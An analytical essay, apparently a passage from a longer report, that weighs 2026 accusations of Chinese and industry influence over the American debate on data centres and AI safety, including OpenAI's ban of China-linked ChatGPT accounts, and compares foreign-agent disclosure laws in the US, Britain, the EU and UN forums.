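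The accusations of 2026 mostly concern data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Many Americans oppose new ones because of the electricity and water they use. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new construction. In May, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), by Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, argued that foreign actors were shaping the opposition through three "vectors": Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits, and the foundations of European billionaires.

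The state media are the easiest to judge. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, blamed data centres for rising American energy prices in October 2025, and the state newspaper *China Daily* ran a similar article the following March. Both published under their own names, so readers could tell where the material came from. Lyman observes that China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. This is a good reason to doubt Beijing's concern for American electricity bills, but it is not evidence of who organises the opposition in an American town.

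The case about the nonprofits is more serious. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, has given about $278 million to six American nonprofits, according to a Fox News estimate that Lyman cites. One of them, the People's Forum, publicly acknowledged his support in 2021. In 2023 the *New York Times* found that groups in the network coordinated their work and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. There is good evidence that Singham funds the groups, and some evidence that they concealed their ties.

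The link between Singham and the Chinese government is the weak point. His groups' articles often agree with Beijing, and some of the groups have worked openly with Chinese state media, but Singham may just believe what they publish. Lyman mentions that the FBI first investigated him in 1974 over his ties to groups it considered hostile to the United States, which suggests that his politics are much older than any dispute about AI. Lyman bases the claim that Beijing supplies the money on a 2024 document in which the Delhi police called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of the network. The police wrote it for a case against NewsClick, an Indian news site, and it contains their accusations, not a court's findings.

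The network's part in the data centre campaign also looks fairly small. CodePink, an anti-war group that got about a quarter of its money from the network, published an article in January 2026 attacking two of Meta's data centres. But most of the other articles Lyman quotes are about American restrictions on selling chips to China. He treats two of Singham's outlets publishing on the same day as a possible sign of coordination, but one article was about chips and the other was about the use of AI in the war with Iran.

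The accusation about foreign billionaires involves the largest sum but is the weakest. In its press release, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) says that the charities of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British businessman Alan Parker gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy. In the report itself, that sum is the total for six foreign-linked donors, of which Wyss and Parker's foundation account for about $1.45 billion. The money has supported many causes, including climate campaigns. A more relevant figure is the roughly $39 million that 12 groups opposing data centres have received from foreign donors, though Lyman doesn't show how much of this paid for work on data centres.

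In the chain of funding that Lyman considers the clearest, the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform and more than 200 other organisations signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres, and the bill followed 107 days later. Lyman thinks this speed suggests coordination. But organisations that sign a joint letter are coordinating in public, and a sympathetic senator can take up their demand without any Swiss involvement. Lyman also doesn't show any link between Wyss and China. He connects Parker's foundation with Beijing through its grants to environmental groups that wanted to reduce emissions from China's building projects abroad.

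The backlash against data centres also has an obvious domestic explanation. In an Ipsos poll reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans opposed the rapid construction of data centres, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. When an opinion is that common, the fact that a group shares it with Beijing is very weak evidence that Beijing controls the group.

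Lyman writes that "none of this is hidden" and leaves it to investigators to find out whether the three streams coordinate. He also acknowledges that Americans have legitimate concerns about water and power. His biography in the report discloses that he used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, which builds infrastructure for digital assets and AI. By the standard he applies to Americans for Financial Reform, that job would be enough to accuse him of speaking for the industry.

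### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at the Senate

On 29 April 2026, Sanders held a panel in the Capitol on the existential threat of AI, which Lyman calls the "culmination" of the influence campaign. Two of the four speakers were Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the Chinese scholars whose remarks MIRI later listed as promising signals from China. Lyman says both are affiliated with the Chinese government and are not independent academics.

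The claim that Xue has official ties is correct, since Xue advises China's cabinet and chairs an expert committee on AI for the science ministry. The evidence about Zeng consists mostly of articles and interviews in state media, including a 2022 piece in *China Daily* that repeated one of Xi Jinping's slogans. But the state controls almost every national newspaper that a Chinese professor could write for at home. Zeng also signed the call to pause large AI experiments, which is a modest sign of independence because a pause would have restricted Chinese developers.

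Lyman gets a date wrong, which makes the panel look more like part of a campaign. He writes that Xue criticised American chip restrictions on CGTN "less than three months" before the event and then took the same position to the Senate. The interview aired in February 2025, 14 months before the panel. Lyman quotes only two of Xue's remarks from the panel, that the race between the two countries is "an inaccurate narrative" and that they need "safe zones" for cooperation. Neither concerns chips or data centres. Sanders had introduced his bill a month before the panel, so the panel can't have inspired it.

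Xue's official role still matters. Listeners should know about it and expect him to avoid embarrassing Beijing. Lyman goes further and argues that the American debate should filter out foreign influence until the two countries have to negotiate about safety. But Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI in the same month that Lyman's report appeared, and senators who want to judge that dialogue would benefit from hearing what Chinese advisers think.

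### The accounts that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains much better evidence of deception. In June the company announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location and asked for comments in English. In a campaign that OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", they posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about power prices. Accounts on X that appeared to be fake then posted the material with links to genuine news stories.

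The users also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which gave OpenAI evidence similar to the private memos that exposed the tobacco companies. The reports described how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and hide the coordination between accounts from the platform. The same users requested insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", which an American worried about an electricity bill would have no reason to do.

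OpenAI is less certain about who sponsored the campaigns. It thinks the people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, but it names neither the company nor the clients. In the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", users requested cartoons that criticised American trade policy and showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. They used vocabulary similar to that of people connected with China's public security system, and one described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

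Neither campaign seems to have persuaded many people. OpenAI found no evidence that "Data Center Bandwagon" had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of a scale for how far such operations spread, and most of the posts it found received little or no engagement. It named no American organisation that worked with the operators. The operators were astroturfing by imitating an existing movement, and the findings give no reason to think that the movement's real members take orders from China.

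OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and because the fake accounts it linked to "Tech and Tariffs" accused it of exposing ChatGPT users' data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the announcement echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. Outsiders also can't inspect the prompts. But OpenAI's admission that the campaigns achieved so little makes its account more believable, since a successful operation would have given it a better case for blaming China for public opposition.

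### How the claims grew in Congress

Others soon repeated these findings with fewer qualifications, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 10 June, Cotton (2026) asked the acting attorney general to investigate foreign influence on the data centre debate. He cited only Lyman's report and the *New York Times* investigation in his footnotes.

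| Original statement | Later version |
|---|---|
| The Delhi police alleged that the Chinese government was Singham's paymaster | Lyman, in his conclusion: the payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese. Cotton: "various investigations have found" it |
| Lyman left open whether the three streams coordinate | Cotton: reports indicate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" |
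| OpenAI thought that a private company with provincial clients was probably responsible | FDD: the operators were "working on behalf of Beijing" |

Someone who read only Cotton's letter could reasonably believe that several inquiries had traced the money to Beijing and that Swiss and British charities belonged to a Chinese network. Sanders replied that Cotton should "talk to people in small Republican towns" whose electricity rates were rising.

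Other Republicans also wrote letters. In early June, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. In a letter to the Justice Department on 21 July, published by Representative Gooden's office (2026), six House members cited both Lyman and OpenAI. They were more careful than Cotton, writing that the reports raised questions and asking the department to find out whether groups had made legally required disclosures. In September, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who each chair a House committee, urged the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits, according to Nomani and Mizell's Fox News report, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (2026).

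The two letters are not independent evidence, because Cotton and the six House members relied on the same report by Lyman, and any error in it could reappear in both. The politicians also differed in how much they conceded. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement about OpenAI's findings, Moolenaar accepted that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" and noted that the Chinese posts had attracted no authentic engagement.

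The six House members cited a Fox News report from June that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. A grand jury could settle more than another letter because it can demand bank records and emails, which might show whether Chinese officials supplied the money or gave instructions.

### The Justice Department's September warning

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public reminder about the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and a related criminal law on agents of foreign governments. Klippenstein's *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (2026) presented the reminder as a threat to people who oppose AI.

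The Justice Department's reminder is worded generally, and the extracts in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* don't mention AI. The reminder concerns people who act "at the direction or control" of a foreign government or other foreign principal. Taking part in a demonstration as a foreign power's agent can create a duty to register or notify the authorities, and failing to do so can lead to up to five years in prison. The department also promised to respect free speech and not to let anyone's political beliefs influence its decisions.

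Klippenstein concedes that the department did not identify any protests. He also says the duty to register applies to anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals, but it applies only to people acting as that power's agents. A resident who opposes a data centre for her own reasons does not have to register, even if her protest furthers the Chinese government's goals.

Klippenstein argues mainly from timing. Two days before the reminder, President Trump had posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Lyman made a similar inference from the 107 days between the coalition's letter and the bill. Klippenstein's is stronger, because Trump heads the branch of government that issued the reminder and had just called the opponents of AI traitors. But it doesn't show why the department acted. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in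 *FARA's Future* (Mondaq), saw the reminder as one of several signs that enforcement was reviving generally. The recent prosecutions they list involve Chinese and Venezuelan interests, and none is about AI.

Campaigners may feel threatened whatever the department intended. Izant and Turgeon (2026), in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*, called the reminder unusual. In May, a White House account had suggested that the journalist Tim Miller should perhaps register as a foreign agent. According to Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign Agent?* (2026), Miller had only shared someone else's paraphrase of an Iranian television report. After that case, someone planning to speak against a data centre might not be very reassured by the department's promises.

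### Anthropic's allies and the industry's

The day after the Justice Department's reminder, safety groups faced a similar accusation involving an American company. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic support organisations that warn about the harms of AI.

"Allies" could mean Anthropic's own employees or donors with no connection to the company. A foundation that worries about AI might support a research institute without consulting Anthropic. The foundation would be an ally in the sense that it and Anthropic want similar policies, but the institute might never have heard from the company. If the foundation owned Anthropic shares, readers would have a better reason to want to know about the grant, though the shareholding still wouldn't show who wrote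 the institute's reports.

The opposing claim is that people with an interest in the AI industry drove the backlash against its critics. Klippenstein points to men close to Trump who had blamed or criticised the opposition before the president did. They include the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is planning a $100 billion data centre in Utah and has lobbied Trump's officials. The same five levels of evidence apply to both claims.

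| | Safety groups serve Anthropic | The industry drove the backlash against AI's critics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Anthropic and many safety groups want more regulation | Trump, Sacks and O'Leary all object to the opposition to data centres |
| Ties | Anthropic's staff donate to political groups that favour regulation | O'Leary has lobbied officials; Lyman worked for Riot Platforms |
| Funding | Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million | OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future |
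| Direction | Not shown by the gifts | Shown for some of Leading the Future's influencer videos, but not for the letters to the Justice Department |
| Concealment | Public First Action does not name its other donors | A contractor ran fake accounts that mocked or impersonated safety advocates |

The "John Doomer" account shows that people working for an industry-funded network tried to discredit safety advocates, but not that they caused the wider backlash, since Cotton and Trump had their own political reasons to attack opponents of data centres. Similarly, Anthropic's gifts to one group don't show that the other groups campaigning for regulation are fronts.

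A safety group could best answer the accusation by publishing its donors' names and the conditions attached to their grants. Publicly criticizing Anthropic on a matter the company cares about would also help. To test the opposing claim, an investigator would want to know who drafted the letters to the Justice Department and who paid for the research behind them.

### Two opposite mistakes

Many of these accusations depend on a chain of claims, each of which sounds plausible. Someone who says that China is behind the moratorium bill, for example, might mean that Beijing directs Singham, that Singham tells the nonprofits what to publish, that the nonprofits steer local campaigns and that those campaigns produced the bill. If, hypothetically, each claim is 70 per cent likely given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. A reader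 who finds each claim believable may not notice that the whole accusation is probably false.

Accusations based on funding chains have the same weakness. A foundation supports many groups, and each group usually has other donors and opinions of its own. Wyss's money reached one of the letter's more than 200 signatories, which is very poor evidence that Wyss influenced the letter, let alone that Beijing did.

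Dismissing every accusation because the accuser is partisan would also be a mistake. Klippenstein describes the government's fears about AI's opponents as a "national security mirage". That may be accurate for most people who attend planning meetings about data centres, but OpenAI found accounts whose operators pretended to be such people. Cotton's exaggerations also don't settle whether Singham has taken instructions from Chinese officials. The *New York Times* published its investigation almost three years before Cotton wrote his letter.

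Prosecutors recently proved this kind of direction in a case unrelated to AI. In May 2026 Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia in California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. According to WilmerHale's lawyers, her plea agreement states that she helped run a supposed news website for Chinese Americans that published material at the direction of Chinese officials, including some that disputed reports of human rights abuses against Uyghurs. Readers who had dismissed suspicions about the site as anti-Chinese prejudice would have been wrong.

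The prosecutors who charged W. E. B. Du Bois were wrong to infer from his support for the Stockholm Appeal that he was under foreign control. Anyone who took his acquittal as proof that Moscow had nothing to do with the petition was probably wrong as well.

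## What do disclosure rules cover, and what do they cost?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), under which prosecutors charged Du Bois, is still the main American rule against hidden foreign sponsorship. Britain launched a similar scheme in 2025, and the EU is negotiating one. Each is meant to protect the politics of one country or bloc, so a speech at a UN meeting in Geneva usually falls outside all three.

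### FARA

A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company, a charity or a private person. According to the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, people become its agents if they do political work inside the United States at its "order, request, or under the direction or control". A request is enough, even without a contract or payment. It can also come through a middleman whose activities the principal directs or largely finances, which would cover a ministry that works through a friendly foundation. Receiving funding or sharing a foreign principal's views does not alone make someone an agent.

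Agents must register within ten days, file their contracts, list the money they received and describe their political activities. They must update this information every six months. They must also label anything they distribute with a conspicuous statement naming the principal, so that officials who don't have time to search a database can still see whom the agent represents.

Academic and scientific work is exempt from registration, but the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the exemption does not cover political activity for the foreign principal. A researcher who develops a test for dangerous AI models with a foreign institute does not have to register. If the institute then asks her to urge Congress to make the test compulsory, she probably does have to register. Agents of foreign companies can instead register under the ordinary lobbying law of 1995, which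 requires less detail, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary of their work.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, compulsory disclosure works perfectly because everyone complies. FARA has worked less well. Registrations fell sharply once the 1995 law offered an alternative, according to Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration*. In 2020 the Justice Department ordered AJ+, an American affiliate of Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* counted 1,879 days without a registration or a lawsuit, though this seems to be the only such order that led to neither.

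Enforcement has also shifted, although the statute hasn't changed. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage" in the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). Prosecutors later dropped foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar because of this limit. But in September the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) directed counterterrorism task forces to investigate NGOs with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. As written, this applies only to NGOs that break FARA or launder money by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. A second presidential memorandum that month ordered officials to check whether groups were spending federal grants on lobbying, according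 to Mondaq.

Prosecutors still win cases that look more like lobbying than spying. In May 2026, a jury convicted former congressman David Rivera of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government in connection with a $50 million contract, according to Mondaq.

The rules may also change soon. In August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final regulation with wider exemptions for companies and law firms, but it gave no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). However, Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) describes advisory opinions in which the department interpreted one of the same exemptions more narrowly. It reports that the department had left these off its page of published opinions, and that the law firm found them through keyword searches. A charity with a foreign donor would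 therefore have trouble working out whether it must register.

### Britain and the EU

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme covers only people who act for a "foreign power", meaning a foreign government, one of its agencies or a ruling party. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025) states that companies don't count as foreign powers, even if a government owns them. Intergovernmental organisations don't count either, so a campaign that WAICO paid for would presumably be exempt, while the same campaign for the Chinese Foreign Ministry would not.

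The foreign power must also direct the work. A request can count as direction if it comes with a reward, a threat or some other control, but an unrestricted grant does not. A right to give orders is not enough either, so the 12 Chinese NGOs whose own rules let the Party intervene would have to register only if the Party actually told them to influence British politics. This definition avoids punishing groups for their funding or their country's laws, but it does not cover most orchestration.

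People who publish an article at a foreign power's direction don't have to register it if the article makes the direction clear. They also don't have to register a response to a government consultation, because a formal response doesn't go directly to a senior official or politician. If Britain had hosted the invented summit, the research centre that submitted a paper edited by a ministry official would not have had to register the submission, but it might have had to register if it published the paper for British readers. A stricter tier, which does not include China, covers any activity at the direction of the Russian or Iranian state, according to the Home Office's *Guide for those registering with FIRS*.

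The EU's proposal covers paid lobbying for governments outside the EU, including contributions to consultations. Lobbyists would join a national register that showed the public which country they worked for, the annual sums involved and their main aims, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*. Parliament's version exempts academic research and excludes grants unrelated to lobbying, as The Brussels Times' *European Parliament backs new transparency rules for third-country lobbying* reports. A state-funded institute could therefore argue that its policy paper was research.

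None of this is law yet. The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2023, and Parliament adopted its position in November 2025. The member governments had agreed on theirs by the beginning of December 2026 and must now negotiate a common text with Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns*.

### The forums' own rules

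An NGO applying for UN consultative status declares its funding to the committee reviewing its application, not to the people it later addresses. It then submits a short report every four years, mainly on its contribution to the UN's work, so if a firm starts funding it just after admission, that funding may go unreported for years.

CECC's staff want the committee to consider how freely NGOs can operate in an applicant's country. They argue that no Chinese NGO can meet the UN's conditions on independence while the Party demands full loyalty. That may be a fair reading of the 1996 resolution, but it would exclude almost every NGO in China, and China sits on the committee that would apply it.

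Expert panels instead require disclosure from individuals. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. WHO's form for its advisers covers the previous four years and has a separate question about tobacco. Paul Dietrich, who sat on a health committee while billing British American Tobacco, would have had to disclose the fee or lie about it, and a false declaration is much easier to prove than influence. People who only send the panel a paper don't have to make these declarations. A researcher paid by a foundation may also name it in good faith without knowing who funds it.

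The tobacco treaty has the strictest rule. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines that advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and industry drafts of laws. The guidelines also advise governments to keep the industry's employees out of their delegations to treaty meetings. They apply to state-owned tobacco companies and to organisations that work to further the industry's interests as well.

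Because the duty falls on officials, a sponsor can't avoid it by failing to register. In 2014 the treaty's members rejected Interpol's application to be an observer, after it accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International. Three years later the company promised about $80 million a year to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which described itself as independent. WHO said it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either.

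Both sponsors were public knowledge. An official who followed Article 5.3 scrupulously could still have taken advice from Dietrich. The rule also assumes that the tobacco industry's interests can't be reconciled with public health, and few governments would say the same of AI developers. Safety institutes need the developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. An AI forum could more easily copy the rule's provisions for publishing meetings than its limits on holding them.

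| Rule | What triggers it | What it reveals | Who enforces it | Does it reach a UN meeting in Geneva? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARA | Political work in the US at a foreign principal's request or direction | Contracts, payments and activities, plus a label | Justice Department | No |
| British scheme | Political influence in the UK at a foreign power's direction | Parts of the arrangement, on a public register | Home Office | Only for messages to a UK audience |
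| EU directive (draft) | Paid lobbying in the EU for an outside government | Country, yearly sums and aims | National authorities | Probably not |
| UN consultative status | An NGO's application | Funding and government ties, to the committee | 19 governments | Yes, but the audience sees only the status |
| Expert panel declarations | Appointment to a panel | The member's own interests | The organisation that runs the panel | Panel members only |
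| Article 5.3 | Officials' dealings with the tobacco industry and its allies | Meetings and their records | Each government | Yes, for tobacco |

### A foundation goes to Geneva

Suppose a firm in country B sells AI models and wants governments to reject compulsory outside testing. It funds a foundation in country A, and the firm's policy staff rewrite the foundation's paper on testing. The foundation then sends three experts to a UN dialogue in Geneva, where they present the paper under the foundation's name.

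FARA doesn't apply, because the experts are not in the United States. If they repeat the presentation to officials in Washington, they may have to register as agents of the foundation. The registration must describe how far other foreign principals finance the foundation, but an American firm is not a foreign principal. The firm's role might therefore stay hidden even after registration if country B is the United States, which it could well be, since many leading developers are American.

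The British scheme and the EU's draft don't apply either, because the sponsor is a company. Even if a ministry in country B had paid for the paper and dictated it, the experts would not have to register in Britain unless they aimed the paper at British officials or readers.

If the foundation has consultative status, the UN committee may know about the firm's money, but not about the rewriting. The foundation may not even need the status, since Google and Disney were on the list for the UN's information society review and neither is an NGO. The experts don't fill in a declaration of interests because they are speakers, not panel members.

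Even if everyone involved obeyed all these rules, the delegates would still not know that an AI developer had paid for the paper and edited it. A journalist might find the payment in the foundation's accounts, if country A makes foundations publish their donors. The developer could make the payment harder to trace by sending it through an American company. Since August 2026, a final rule has permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the Treasury, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026).

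### The case against broad rules

On paper, FARA already comes close to the obvious remedy of making every group with foreign money or contacts register. Read literally, it could cover charities, universities, think tanks and trade associations, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026). Because so many groups could be in violation, officials have to choose whom to pursue, and the memoranda of February and September 2025 show how much that choice can change.

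Honest groups also bear most of the burden. A FARA registrant pays $305 for each foreign principal when it registers and again every six months. Its staff who work for the principal must file their own forms, and it must keep its correspondence for inspection. A university could manage this, but a charity with four employees might refuse the foreign grant instead. A front group that intends to lie avoids the fees and paperwork, although it risks prosecution.

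Broad labels are also uninformative. Suppose a forum has 100 NGOs, 10 of which are fronts, and all the fronts and 40 of the independent NGOs have some foreign funding. If the law labels all 50 as foreign agents, four out of five labels are misleading. Delegates who trust the labels will discount 40 independent groups. If delegates notice how often the labels mislead and start ignoring them, the labels will no longer help them identify the 10 fronts.

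A hostile government can use such a law against independent groups, as Russia has done. From 2012, NGOs that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" had to call themselves foreign agents, a phrase that suggests spying to Russians. The authorities fined the election monitor Golos over a foreign human rights prize, although Golos said it had refused the money. In 2015 they listed the Dynasty Foundation, which funded Russian science, because its Russian founder kept his own fortune abroad, and the foundation closed. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, for failing to put the foreign agent label on its publications. Since a 2022 law, "foreign influence" has been enough, even without foreign money.

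In 2024, despite mass protests, Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring NGOs and media with more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The law treats foreign funding as evidence of foreign direction. Many refused to register. In 2025 the ruling party added a second law, which it presented as a translation of FARA, with prison terms of up to five years. The party also required government approval for foreign grants. Russian officials had also cited FARA as the model for their own law. Even if Georgia's translation is exact, a group there depends on Georgian prosecutors and courts to interpret the word "request" reasonably.

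There is less evidence from elsewhere. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a Hungarian law that made NGOs with foreign donors register and label themselves as foreign-funded, partly because it could create a climate of distrust towards them. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without Stigmatisation* warns that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey could present the EU's directive as support for their own foreign-agent laws. The European Parliament has tried to prevent this by requiring neutral wording in the registers and banning penalties based only on being registered.

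In December 2025, 26 US state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to criminally investigate two environmental groups, largely because a British charity funds them. Lawyers now tell nonprofits with foreign donors to get legal advice, though lawyers have a financial interest in saying so. Both are reasons to expect some groups to keep quiet, but they don't show how many have. Those groups are hard to count because one that decides not to attend a meeting leaves no record of what it would have said.

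### Narrower options

Forums could instead require every participant, foreign or not, to disclose a few facts, and let the audience judge. The same rule would apply to Human Rights Watch, Microsoft and the China Society for Human Rights Studies, so nobody would have to decide which NGOs are authentic, a task the UN human rights office has refused.

If every speaker had to declare their funding, the speakers' list and the first page of each paper would name the organisation's main funders and whoever paid for the work. In the Geneva case, this would reveal the firm. It would also have exposed the tobacco companies behind the International Tobacco Growers' Association, unless the association had lied. It would not have exposed the CIA, because the Congress for Cultural Freedom could truthfully have named the Farfield Foundation as its funder. To prevent this, the declaration would have to name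 the original source of the money, which an honest recipient may not know. A funding declaration also would not show who edited the text. Asking whether anyone outside the organisation had written or changed it would have covered the Hong Kong department that reportedly edited Halo Fund's submission.

A published list of participants and their employers would have let outsiders check whether seven delegates to the European AI standards committee really had the same line manager. It would have shown much less about consultants, because it would name their consultancy rather than its client. Lists can also endanger people. The Tibetan and Uyghur campaigners whom strangers photographed in Geneva would be easier to find if the UN published their names in advance. Organisers could withhold a person's name on request but still publish who funds their organisation, so that sponsors could not use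 the exception to hide. Even a list of institutions might keep some people away from private expert dialogues, which they attend partly because their attendance is kept confidential.

Requiring consultants to name their clients would test the allegation that large technology companies pay consultants to sit on national standards committees. The rule would also have covered Dietrich's monthly fee. Because a company could pay through a law firm or a trade association, consultants would have to name the client who ultimately benefits. Some consultants have confidentiality agreements and would have to give up either the client or their committee seat. The standards bodies would have to adopt the rule themselves or the EU would have to impose it, because the Ombudsman could only make suggestions to the European Commission.

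None of the three would have changed much for CnAISDA, whose scholars already say they represent China. All three would also miss an adviser who helps a government draft its position at home but never enters the forum.
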